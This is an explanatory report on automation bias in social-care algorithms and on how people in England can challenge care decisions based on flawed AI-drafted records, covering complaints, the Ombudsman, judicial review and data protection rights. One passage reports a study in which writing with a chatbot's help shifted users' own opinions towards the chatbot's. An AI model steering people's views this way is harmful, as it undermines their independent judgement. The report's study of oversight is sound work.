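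The trial is strong evidence that social workers do not inevitably follow a score. It did not include deliberately wrong scores, so it can't show how many errors the teams would have caught. The conditions also made independent judgement easier, because the teams heard the allegation read aloud before they saw the score, had to reach a unanimous decision, and had been trained with examples in which following the score would be a mistake. The tool's designers led the wider research programme that included the trial, but Grimon and Mills registered their main outcomes in advance and took them from hospital records that the designers did not control.

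### What makes deference more likely

Kawakami and colleagues studied the same Allegheny hotline and found that some staff did defer. They observed and interviewed nine hotline workers and four supervisors, apparently during the same visits that Cheng and colleagues used, so the two sets of interviews are not independent. Some staff said they had agreed with high scores against their own judgement. An internal team reviewed overrides at monthly meetings, and staff believed there was an unspoken limit on how many they could make. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

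To override the score, supervisors also had to write down their reasons, a step the designers had added to encourage reflection. Staff found this tedious, and some avoided it by agreeing with the score. A researcher who only counted how often staff followed the score would have taken these decisions as a sign of trust.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors when correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The Allegheny figures also suggest that effort matters. Before the tool was introduced, staff screened in 58 per cent of the cases that would have met the mandatory threshold, and afterwards they screened in 71 per cent. But the score, the label and the supervisor's approval were all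 introduced at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the effort of overriding.

Being answerable for a decision does not always increase deference. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people have to explain. Social workers who must explain how a client manages in the bath have a reason to check the record, while those who must explain only why they departed from the software have a reason to leave its result alone. A council could ask for reasons whether they agree with the software or not, which would remove the advantage of agreeing but create more paperwork.

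Staff in Allegheny could send comments about doubtful scores, but they rarely received answers they found useful. Some described the replies as dismissive and had stopped commenting. They also thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before. Other research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after they see it repeat a mistake. A worker who never hears how a case turned out can't learn from its mistakes in this way. Both findings fit the idea that workers defer because they get little feedback, but neither study tested it by giving feedback to some social workers and withholding it from others.

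People who poorly understand a tool may defer to it or distrust it. The county had told its staff little about how the score worked because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the answer they wanted. Staff guessed instead, and even bet on what the next score would be. Many believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, though a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor watched a score drop from 14 to 7 with no visible change in the information. Such surprises made some staff distrust the tool altogether. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it can lead people to ignore a good warning.

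Inexperience is a more worrying factor, because it will grow as the tools spread. Earlier studies, many of them in cockpits, hospitals or industrial control rooms, linked automation bias to people's experience, their confidence in their own decisions, time pressure and complicated tasks. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that Allegheny's staff caught errors partly because they had learned to screen calls without a score, and asked whether later recruits would do as well. By 2021, four of the nine hotline workers interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues had never done the job without a score. No published comparison seems to show whether they caught fewer errors. The same question applies to social workers who learn to write assessments by editing AI drafts.

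A score can also make an outcome look more certain than it is. In Colorado, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14 per cent chance of entering foster care, though a reader might take it for 75 per cent. Even children with the top score of 20 had an estimated chance of only 48 per cent. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score. Neither the Colorado trial nor the Allegheny studies varied how the risk was presented, so they don't show whether a percentage, a range or a verbal description would have led to different decisions.

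The concern with AI transcription tools is their fluent prose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which writing with a chatbot's help shifted both the opinions in people's text and their own opinions towards those the chatbot suggested. A social worker who edits a draft about Joan might likewise come to remember the visit as the draft describes it. That would be harder to correct than a failure to proofread, because the worker would check the record against a memory the draft had already altered.

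There seems to be no published experiment that tests this with social workers and care records. Researchers could run one fairly easily by filming a simulated assessment, putting known errors in the AI draft, and asking some workers to edit it and others to write their own notes. They could then count the errors in both sets of signed records, and ask the workers a week later what the person being assessed had said. For now, the evidence on how social workers check drafts consists mainly of their own accounts.

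### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring a person to review the algorithm's output. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the checking they require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check reassures people about a system that may be inaccurate, unfair or too rigid, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool and avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

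Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and the public should be able to review its justification. Under this approach, Joan's council could not treat "a social worker checks every draft" as a safeguard until it had some evidence of how many errors its social workers catch.

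The results from Allegheny and Colorado are the strongest evidence against Green's first objection. Hotline staff noticed many wrong scores, and the Colorado teams made better decisions with a score than without one. If Green's claim is that people can never oversee an algorithm well, these studies contradict it. They do not show that requiring human review is enough by itself, because the staff also had independent information, discretion to disagree and colleagues to consult. A council can meet a rule that "a human decides" without providing any of these. Data protection law includes a related test of whether human involvement was meaningful.

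Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue, with good evidence, that staff with a score are safer than a score used alone. Green asks whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm at all, and showing that a person catches some of its errors does not answer that question. Grimon and Mills come closest to answering it because they compared teams with and without a score, but their result applies to one tool in one county.

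His second objection applies even where staff check carefully. A supervisor who overrides a score helps one family, but the next family with similar records still gets the same score. In Allegheny, several staff thought the tool predicted the wrong thing, because they had to decide whether a child was safe now and it estimated what might happen over two years. They could disregard the score in individual cases, but they couldn't change what the tool predicted. Taking away the power to override, as Australia did in its home care assessments, would remove even that protection. In a case like Joan's, a conscientious social worker may correct the record and restore the £40 a week, while the council goes on using the same software for everyone else.

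## How can a care decision be challenged in England?

A year later, Joan's care package now includes two visits a night from a carer who helps her to the toilet. At her annual review, she tells the social worker that she still gets up two or three times a night and is frightened of falling. The AI transcription tool drafts a summary that covers washing, meals and getting about in the daytime but leaves out what she said about the nights. The social worker signs it, a manager reads it, and the council ends the night visits. The council writes to tell Joan that it has reviewed her needs and that the new package meets them.

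She does not know that software wrote the summary. On most routes of challenge this hardly matters, because she can simply argue that the council cut her care without considering her nights. The main routes for adults are these:

| Route | Time limit | Cost | What the reviewer can examine | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a correction or reassessment | None | Free | Facts and judgement | Correct the record, reassess, restore care |
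| Council complaint | Normally 12 months | Free | Facts, procedure and, in principle, judgement | The same, plus an apology or payment |
| Ombudsman | Normally 12 months | Free | Fault, and the harm it caused | Recommend a remedy |
| Judicial review | Promptly, and within three months | Court and legal fees, and possibly the council's costs | Lawfulness | Cancel the decision and require a new one |

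Joan does not have to complain before she applies for judicial review. If she does complain first, the three-month time limit for applying keeps running while she waits for an answer.

### Asking the council to look again

Joan, or her daughter on her behalf, can ask the social worker or a team leader to reconsider. The council must give Joan a written record of the assessment, its decision on eligibility with reasons, and her care plan. If she compares these with what she remembers saying, she can see that what she said about the nights is missing. The Care Act also requires the council to review her plan on reasonable request and to involve her when it changes the plan.

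She needs to ask the council to correct the record by adding a sentence about her nights, and to reconsider the package, because the correction alone won't bring the carer back. A social worker who remembers the conversation could agree to both within days. Data protection law gives her a separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

The same letter should ask the council to keep the audio, the transcript and the unedited draft. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that some transcription tools delete audio within 30 days as standard, so the recording could disappear before anyone opens a formal complaint.

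*Challenging adult social care decisions in England and Wales*, published by the Equality and Human Rights Commission in February 2023, gives the fullest account of how these routes work in practice. The Commission, which is the equality regulator, surveyed 153 of the 174 councils responsible for adult social care and heard from people who draw on care, carers, lawyers and advocates. All but 3 per cent of the councils accepted informal challenges.

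### The council's complaints procedure

Regulations from 2009 require every English council to have a formal complaints procedure for adult social care, but leave most of its design to the council. The council must acknowledge a complaint within three working days, offer to discuss how it will handle the complaint, and reply within six months, though it can extend this deadline. Leicestershire County Council, for example, allows a service manager up to 40 working days to respond, and a head of service up to 20 more if the person who complained is still unhappy. The council can also commission an independent investigation, but commissioned none in 2025–26.

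A complaint should allow Joan to dispute the social worker's judgement as well as the facts. If the council accepts that she gets up at night but thinks she can manage with a commode by the bed, she can argue that she cannot. In the Equality and Human Rights Commission's survey, 93 per cent of councils said they would accept further evidence in such a dispute, and 84 per cent said they would consider a fresh assessment. But some people told the Commission's inquiry that the complaint handler had checked only whether staff followed the procedure.

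The reviewer may also be close to the original decision. In 23 per cent of English councils, a colleague from the decision-maker's team considered the complaint, and in 7 per cent the decision-maker did. If Joan's social worker handles her complaint by rereading the signed summary, they may find nothing about her nights and conclude that she never mentioned them.

The inquiry heard of complaints that took up to two years, and of some that councils resolved months after the person had died. The council can provide interim care while it investigates, but has no duty to do so. Without it, a six-month wait for a reply would leave Joan getting up alone on about 180 nights.

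### The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman

If the council rejects her complaint, Joan can go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates councils and all adult care providers in England, including those that people pay for themselves. The Ombudsman normally expects her to finish the council's procedure first. She has 12 months to complain from when she first knew of the problem, and the Ombudsman can accept a late complaint for good reason. This helps people who discover an error only at the next annual review.

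The Ombudsman looks for "fault", meaning something wrong in how the council acted, and for "injustice", meaning harm that the fault caused. If it finds no fault in how the council reached a decision, it cannot question the outcome.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Southwark (25 022 302)* (2026) shows how this rule works. A mother complained that the council's assessment of her son was inaccurate, partly because it recorded a cooking course she said he had never taken. The Ombudsman declined to investigate. The council had decided he could manage his own nutrition because he could prepare simple meals, so a mistake about the course would not have changed the result. The mother also disagreed with the officer's professional opinion, but that was not evidence of fault.

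Joan's complaint is stronger if the file shows that nobody considered her needs at night. The council then made its decision without relevant information, which is a flaw in how it decided, whatever caused the gap. The social worker's signature doesn't correct that flaw. Failing to check the draft could be a further fault, particularly if the council's own policy required a check. But on the reasoning in the Southwark case, complaining about that failure will achieve little for Joan unless it may have affected her care, and an accurate draft would have done her no harm even if nobody checked it.

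A distorted summary is harder to challenge than an incomplete one. Suppose the draft had stated that Joan "manages at night with some difficulty". The file would contain a conclusion about her nights under a professional's name, so an investigator could easily mistake the dispute for a difference of opinion. Joan would need the audio, the original draft or her daughter's account to show that the record was wrong. Evidence about the AI tool is most useful to her when the paperwork looks sound.

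The Ombudsman has often dealt with the same kinds of error in cases where nobody mentioned AI. In *Nottingham City Council (25 000 183)* (2026), the council had reduced a man's care hours without an assessment or a suitable explanation. It settled the outstanding balance with his care provider and agreed to apologise. Joan could rely on similar facts without knowing what software her council uses.

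Local Government Lawyer's *London borough produced reports and assessments using incorrect information* describes an older type of recording error. A GP had referred a child to a specialist who could rule out sexual abuse. Three days later, the council wrote that the child "had" a sexually transmitted infection, and it repeated this in later reports and assessments. The Ombudsman compared the documents and found fault. It did not need to establish why somebody had recorded a possibility as a fact, and it would presumably take the same approach if a language model had made the error.

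If the Ombudsman upholds Joan's complaint, it will probably recommend an apology, a new assessment and perhaps a payment for the months without night care. It does not usually set the number of visits itself. It cannot force the council to comply, but councils and providers nearly always do. The Ombudsman may decline to investigate if the council has already put the problem right. In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council (25 014 122)* (2026), the council had apologised and reissued a family's assessment without the incorrect information, and the Ombudsman decided that an investigation would achieve nothing more.

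**How often complaints succeed.** In 2025–26 the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 3,938 complaints and enquiries about adult social care, investigated 904 cases and upheld 77 per cent of those it investigated (*Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually*, 2026). It was satisfied with how organisations carried out its recommendations in 99.8 per cent of cases. In an earlier annual review, the uphold rate was 79 per cent, and assessment and care planning was the Ombudsman's largest area of work (*Ombudsman calls for reform of adult care complaints in annual review*).

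These rates are less encouraging than they look. Seventy-seven per cent of 904 is about 700 upheld cases, or roughly 18 for every 100 complaints and enquiries received. Some of the rest will have been questions, or complaints that people brought before the council had answered them. A complaint also counts as upheld if the only fault was a late reply, so the figure does not show how many people got their care back.

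### The missing appeal

None of these routes gives Joan an appeal on the merits, in which an independent body could decide how much help she needs at night. Section 72 of the Care Act 2014 allows ministers to set up such appeals against councils' care decisions.

In early 2016 the government announced that appeals would begin in April 2020. It later changed its policy and, in a December 2021 white paper, postponed the idea while other reforms went ahead. Ministers have not brought section 72 into force. A woman with a long history of disputes with her council then took the government to the High Court. Glenister, who was the government's barrister in the case, explains the ruling in *The Care Act 2014 and appeal mechanisms*.

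The woman argued that ministers should have held a public consultation, and that the lack of an appeal breached both her common-law right of access to justice and her right to respect for private life under article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court rejected all three arguments. It found that earlier consultations had not committed the government to hold another. Parliament had allowed ministers to create appeals but had not required them to, and people could still go to the Ombudsman or the courts. She sought permission to take the consultation and article 8 points further.

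The judge asked whether the existing system prevented people from reaching a court at all. A system can pass that test and still work badly for most of the people who use it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had some support from lawyers for an appeal, and a few contributors wanted a specialist tribunal like the one that hears disputes about special educational needs. Others feared that another procedure would add to the confusion or stop people using judicial review.

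Scotland has gone further than England without creating a tribunal. Since 2017 its public services ombudsman has been able to question the professional judgement in a social work decision as well as the procedure. Wales has no statutory appeal either, but an investigator from outside the council handles the second stage of a formal complaint before the complaint can go to the Welsh ombudsman.

About a third of English councils have set up their own appeals process for at least some care decisions. Cornwall Council accepts appeals about eligibility, the results of assessments and reviews, and care plans. It expects people to try to settle the matter informally first. Joan could use this process to argue that her nights were missing and that the new package was too small. But she would have only four weeks from receiving the completed document to appeal, and the council would be running the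 appeal against its own decision.

### Judicial review

Judicial review takes place in the High Court. Joan's solicitor normally starts with a letter under the "pre-action protocol", which sets out what the council did wrong and what would settle the matter. The council should reply within 14 days, or sooner if the case is urgent. Many disputes can be settled at this stage, and lawyers told the Equality and Human Rights Commission that this can be quicker than a complaint. If the council refuses to settle, Joan asks a judge for permission to proceed. If her claim is arguable, she will get permission and the case will go to a full hearing.

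She can ask the court for an interim order to keep the night visits going, and a complaint offers no equivalent. For someone at risk of a fall, that order may matter more than the final judgment.

The court will not decide how many visits she needs, so her lawyer has to argue that the missing nights amount to a legal error. The lawyer can do this in several ways.

| Legal argument | In Joan's case | Must she prove that AI was involved? |
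|---|---|---|
| The council ignored a relevant matter | It cut her night care without considering her nights | No |
| It relied on an irrelevant matter | It counted on help from a relative who appears in the summary but not in her life | No |
| It made a mistake of fact | The record states that she sleeps through | No, but the audio could prove the mistake |
| It gave inadequate reasons | The letter doesn't explain why the visits are no longer necessary | No |
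| It failed to involve her | Nobody discussed the cut with her before making it | No |
| It made inadequate inquiries | It relied on the tool without finding out whether it was reliable | Yes |

A mistake of fact is hard to establish. In a 2004 asylum case, *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Court of Appeal held that the mistake must concern an existing fact that is "uncontentious and objectively verifiable", that the claimant must not have caused the mistake, and that it must have played a material part in the decision. A recording of Joan describing her nights could meet that test. If the council has deleted it and the social worker remembers the visit differently, the fact is in dispute, and judges in judicial reviews seldom hear witnesses to settle such disputes. Her lawyer would probably lead with the needs the council ignored, which the judge can see from the council's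 own documents.

The duty to make adequate inquiries is the only argument on the list aimed at the software itself. It comes from a 1976 dispute over grammar schools in Tameside. The education secretary had ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for grammar schools in time. He knew that teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

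Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that a public body which lets AI materially influence a decision should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, and should inquire more thoroughly the more it relies on the system. On this view, a council that had measured only the hours its transcription tool saved would be in a weak position if a judge asked what it knew about the tool's errors.

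This argument is about how the law should develop. The present test favours councils, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this test is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing test can be adequate, because information about the system's reliability may be essential to a rational decision. The argument also applies better to a risk score or a budget formula, which recommends a result, than to Joan's summary, which only described a conversation.

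If Joan wins, the court will usually quash the decision, and the council will have to make it again. The court will normally refuse to do this if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. The new decision may also go against her. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of Elaine McDonald, who needed help to use a commode at night. It held by four to one that Kensington and Chelsea council could provide incontinence pads instead of a night carer, although she was not incontinent. The European Court of Human Rights later found a breach of her rights only for the period before the council had properly reassessed her, and awarded her €1,000. Both rulings came before the Care Act, but Joan's council could still record her night-time needs accurately and then choose a cheaper way to meet them.

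### Children's services and the family court

Complaints about a disabled child's social care follow a different procedure from complaints about an adult's. It is free and open to the child, parents, foster carers and others with a sufficient interest, who must normally complain within 12 months. The council first tries to settle the matter locally, usually within 10 working days. At the second stage, an investigating officer looks into the complaint alongside an independent person from outside the council, within 25 working days, or up to 65 if the case is complicated. A review panel can then examine how the council handled the complaint, and after that the family can go to the Ombudsman.

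This procedure gives families more independent scrutiny than Joan gets, but it is slow and doesn't cover everything. For example, councils handle many complaints about child protection investigations separately. In *Bracknell Forest Council (24 021 624)*, a mother had completed the second stage. The Ombudsman largely agreed with its findings but found that the council had offered her too little for its delays, including its delay in handling her complaint.

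Children's cases also show that it can help to argue that the council failed to involve someone. In *Liverpool City Council (25 008 298)* (2026), a mother listed what she believed were inaccuracies in assessment reports. The Ombudsman found fault because the council had not engaged properly with her son during its assessment and had not properly investigated the concerns. By contrast, in *Brighton & Hove City Council (25 023 989)* (2026), the Ombudsman declined a father's complaint about the contents of an assessment. It saw no worthwhile outcome for him and thought Social Work England, the profession's regulator, was better placed to consider his concerns about the social worker.

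If the council asks a family court for an order to take a child into care, it has to prove the facts it relies on, and the parents can challenge its documents and have their lawyer question the social worker. Legal aid is available to parents in these cases whatever their income. Suppose an AI summary leaves out a father's account of getting up three times a night to settle his baby, and the council cites the record as evidence that he neglects her. The judge can hear from both him and the social worker and decide which account is more likely to be true. The Ombudsman generally can't look at evidence that a court has dealt with, so the father needs to raise the error during the case.

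Missing audio is a serious problem when a judge has to decide what someone said. The legal charity JUSTICE, as reported by Hilborne, gives the example of a parent who denies having voiced the suicidal thoughts that a social worker's record attributes to them. If the recording no longer exists, the judge lacks the best evidence of what the parent said. JUSTICE adds that a parent who did voice such thoughts could falsely claim that the AI made them up, and nobody could disprove it. Police and prosecutors already have a joint procedure that stresses the need to keep the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it. JUSTICE wants the family justice system to agree its own standard.

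### Has anyone ruled on an AI-written care record?

As of early December 2026, no published Ombudsman decision or court judgment appears to address whether an error in an AI-written care record made a care decision faulty or unlawful. Such errors may well have caused some of the ordinary complaints about inaccurate assessments, but the published decision would not show this if neither the person nor the investigator knew that the council had used AI.

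The closest case is *Cornwall County Council v M*, which a family court heard in September 2026. An independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot to help write five assessments of parents and relatives for care proceedings about three children. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) reports that some of the later assessments still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts. One comment described the new version as "about half the length" and more likely to withstand cross-examination.

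The judge saw no significant issue with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or tidy up grammar. He also thought that the family court's rule requiring experts to account for other people's contributions could apply to AI. But the case concerned an expert's reports to a court, and leftover text revealed the use of AI, whereas Joan's summary contains no such clue.

*AI in the family courts*, by a family lawyer who blogs as julia507, describes two other, contrasting cases. In one, a witness had used AI to prepare a statement and reportedly answered long questioning about it, but the judge was still unsure how it had been written and was cautious about how far to rely on it. In the other, the Home Office had refused a woman asylum based on a policy document that, a senior judge found, appears never to have existed. The judge thought the refusal letter bore the hallmarks of AI use, but the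 refusal had lost its basis once nobody could produce the document, whether or not AI had invented it.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI in preparing evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). If that became a rule, it could cover a council officer's statement in Joan's judicial review, but it might not cover the attached care summary, which contains the error.

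### Who gets as far as a challenge?

All these routes depend on somebody knowing about them and being willing to use them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission found that about nine in ten councils had procedures for telling people how to challenge a decision, but only 42 per cent always directed them to independent advice. Only 29 per cent published the information in Easy Read, a format for people with learning disabilities, and 3 per cent in British Sign Language. Most of the other councils could supply these formats, but only to people who asked.

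Others don't complain because they are afraid or resigned. The inquiry cites a Carers UK survey of 13,415 carers, in which 32 per cent said worry about the consequences was a barrier to complaining and 47 per cent thought complaining would make little difference. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for all carers, but advice providers also told the inquiry that people fear losing care. Joan too depends on the council for her daytime care, and might hesitate to accuse her social worker of signing a false record.

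Access to advocates also varies. If Joan had substantial difficulty understanding the process or expressing her views, and had nobody suitable to support her, the council would have to provide an independent advocate for her assessment and care planning. She would have no similar general right to an advocate for a complaint about social care, although she would for a complaint about the NHS. Two-thirds of councils paid for advocacy beyond the legal minimum, while a fifth did not.

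Legal help is even scarcer. Research cited by the inquiry found that the number of community care cases taken on at the first stage of legal aid fell by three-quarters in the ten years to 2022. Solicitors said the fixed fees rarely covered the hours needed to work through a complicated care history. A dispute involving AI would take even more hours if the solicitor also had to obtain drafts, logs and recordings. People who did find a lawyer had often spent months on a complaint first, and by then the three-month limit for judicial review had passed.

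## What do data protection and AI laws add?

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, which govern how organisations use information about identifiable people, give Joan rights she can use for free and without a solicitor. Some of these rights cover everything the council holds about her. Others apply only when software has effectively taken the decision, and the council will usually deny that it has because a social worker signed the decision.

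### The UK rules on solely automated decisions

Article 22, a rule the UK inherited from the EU, barred organisations from making important decisions about people by software alone, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover decisions made before then. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

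The amended UK GDPR (still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) applies its special rules on automated decisions only to those that are both solely automated and significant. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

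The most detailed guidance on these tests is still a draft, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published for consultation on 31 March 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September with the same powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator must write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and plans to base it partly on this guidance, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). On 13 November the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its AI guidance as forthcoming. The draft shows how the regulator would probably treat a complaint, but courts don't have to follow it.

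Care decisions should easily pass the test of significance. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists approving or refusing access to a public service among the legal effects of automated decision-making (ADM). It adds that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for someone at risk. Ending Joan's night visits would meet the test on either ground.

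It can be less clear whether the software made a "decision" at all. The regulator takes the word to mean a conclusion reached by evaluating personal information, and excludes software that merely applies a simple rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A council could argue that its £4-a-point budget formula is such a rule. Joan could reply that the formula weighs facts about her health and family to work out how much support she gets. That is closer to another of the draft's examples, in which software decides whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. But that example involves profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so the draft doesn't settle whether a fixed scoring formula makes a decision.

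### Does a signature count as human involvement?

Under the draft, the person should assess each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. A token signature is not enough, and neither are spot checks, because they leave some decisions with no human attention. The organisation should also record what the person did.

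If a manager approves 60 software-generated care budgets in an hour by clicking through a list, the decisions would probably be solely automated, even with the manager's name on all of them, because a minute is not enough time to consider each file. The same is true if a social worker enters the answers but cannot change the resulting budget, since the draft expressly treats a system as automated when a person only supplies the data. A review does not count as human involvement if it happens after the council has sent its letter and withdrawn the care.

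Joan's case is different because people applied the eligibility test and chose the package, although the software wrote the main evidence. The social worker met her and could have rewritten the draft, and a manager read the record before ending the night visits. Joan could argue that neither of them considered the relevant facts, because the summary left out her needs at night. A court is unlikely to accept this, because it would make every decision based on an incomplete file an automated one. A care decision signed by a social worker therefore usually falls outside Articles 22A to 22D, even if AI wrote the whole assessment.

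Borderline cases depend on how much checking is enough. In one of the draft's examples, a human resources manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness. The regulator counts this as meaningful involvement but doesn't say what else the manager looked at or how long the review took. A council could cite the example to defend a fairly brief check.

The regulator took a stricter position in 2019, in a post quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate tool. The council therefore needs evidence of what the reviewer read and considered.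 The post also said that reviewers should feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. The Allegheny hotline staff who believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides would not have met that standard, even though they had the formal power to disagree.

The ICO investigated recruitment software and found that many employers who claimed to have human review applied it inconsistently or superficially, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that several were unaware, or did not acknowledge, that they were making solely automated decisions. There seems to be no equivalent study of councils. Social workers' involvement may be more genuine than that of recruiters, who often screen people they have never met, but a manager or panel who approves budgets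 from a screen is in much the same position as a recruiter.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that list situations in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out token signatures or to make a quick check sufficient.

### Health data and the four safeguards

Nearly every care decision uses health data, a "special category" of data that the law protects more strictly. Article 22B forbids significant decisions that are solely automated and based even partly on such data, with two exceptions. The first applies when the person has given explicit consent. The second applies when there is a substantial public interest in using the data and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

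Consent is a weak basis for the council's decision, because Joan depends on the council for care and may not feel free to refuse. The council would more likely argue that the law authorises the decision. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) interprets that condition broadly, so no statute has to mention automation as long as the organisation has the power to act and automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to do so. An apparently strict ban may therefore only require the council to document good reasons. Joan's best response would be to cite the Care Act, which requires the council to involve her in the assessment and use a trained and competent assessor. Software alone probably could not satisfy those duties.

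When a solely automated decision is lawful, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The council must give Joan information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that the information has to concern her own case, including which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result, so a copy of the privacy notice isn't enough. It adds that the reviewer should see the original facts and any new evidence from Joan, and must be able to change the decision.

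The council has one month to act on Joan's request, with up to two more if it is complicated. An ordinary complaint can take six months or longer. But the reviewer can work for the same council and reach the same conclusion again, so this is not an independent appeal on the merits. The draft also asks organisations to monitor how often reviewers change results, because frequent changes may point to a faulty system. Such monitoring could help other people in Joan's position who never complain.

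Under these rules, a council that admits its software makes the decisions must explain each one and review it on request. It can claim that neither duty applies if it puts a social worker's name on the same output, and the evidence of how carefully the social worker checked is in the council's own files.

### Rights that apply whoever decided

Joan can ask for a copy of the personal data the council holds about her, no matter who or what wrote it. This right of access covers the audio, the transcript, the unedited draft and any risk score, including copies that a supplier keeps for the council. The council normally has one month to reply and can't usually charge. It only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, so Joan should give the date of the visit and ask for each version of the record. She can also ask who has received her data. If the answer includes a transcription company,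 that is a good clue that the social worker used AI.

The council may withhold social work records if disclosing them would be likely to cause serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must also consider the privacy of other people on a recording, such as Joan's daughter.

Joan can obtain only data that still exists. Once someone has requested data, deliberately destroying it to avoid disclosure is a crime, but a council has a defence if it would have deleted the data anyway. Because transcription files are deleted after 30 or 90 days, Joan should also use her right to restrict processing under Article 18 of the UK GDPR, which lets her require the council to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim. A planned judicial review should qualify, but it is less clear whether a complaint to the Ombudsman would.

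**Correcting a fact.** Under Article 16, Joan can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The Data Protection Act defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". If the record states that Joan told the social worker she sleeps through the night, the audio can prove it wrong. If it leaves out what she said about her nights, she can ask the council to add it. The council must then pass the correction to each organisation that received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The home care company's copy should change too, which would stop the error coming back at the next review.

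An opinion in a care record, such as "Joan manages adequately at night", is harder to correct than a fact. The regulator considers an opinion difficult to call inaccurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and whose it is. The council may only offer to add a note that Joan disagrees. This protects social workers' ability to record honest concerns, for example about a parent who denies neglect, but it also makes an AI error harder to remove once it sounds like a professional judgement.

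Joan can reply in two ways. The first is to find and correct the fact behind the opinion. If the social worker thought Joan managed because the draft said she slept through the night, correcting that fact removes the reason for the judgement. The second is to argue that the record is wrong about whose opinion it contains, since the software composed the sentence and the social worker never formed that view. The council would answer that the social worker adopted it by signing the record, and no published ruling appears to have settled the point. The first reply is safer because Joan doesn't have to prove what the social worker was thinking.

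A risk score raises a similar problem. Joan cannot prove it inaccurate from her own experience, but if the data behind it omit a fall, she can have them corrected. After any correction she still has to ask for a new decision, but the old one will be much harder to defend.

If the council refuses, Joan can complain to its data protection staff. Organisations have had a specific duty to handle such complaints since 19 June 2026, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland. She can then go to the Information Commission, which can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million, or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. But this power gives her little assurance that anyone will look at her file. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that campaigners had threatened the regulator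 with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. Joan can also ask a court to order the correction, but that would involve the cost and delay that a complaint was meant to avoid.

### When the score is the decision

The EU still has the older form of Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted this right more generously than its literal wording suggests.

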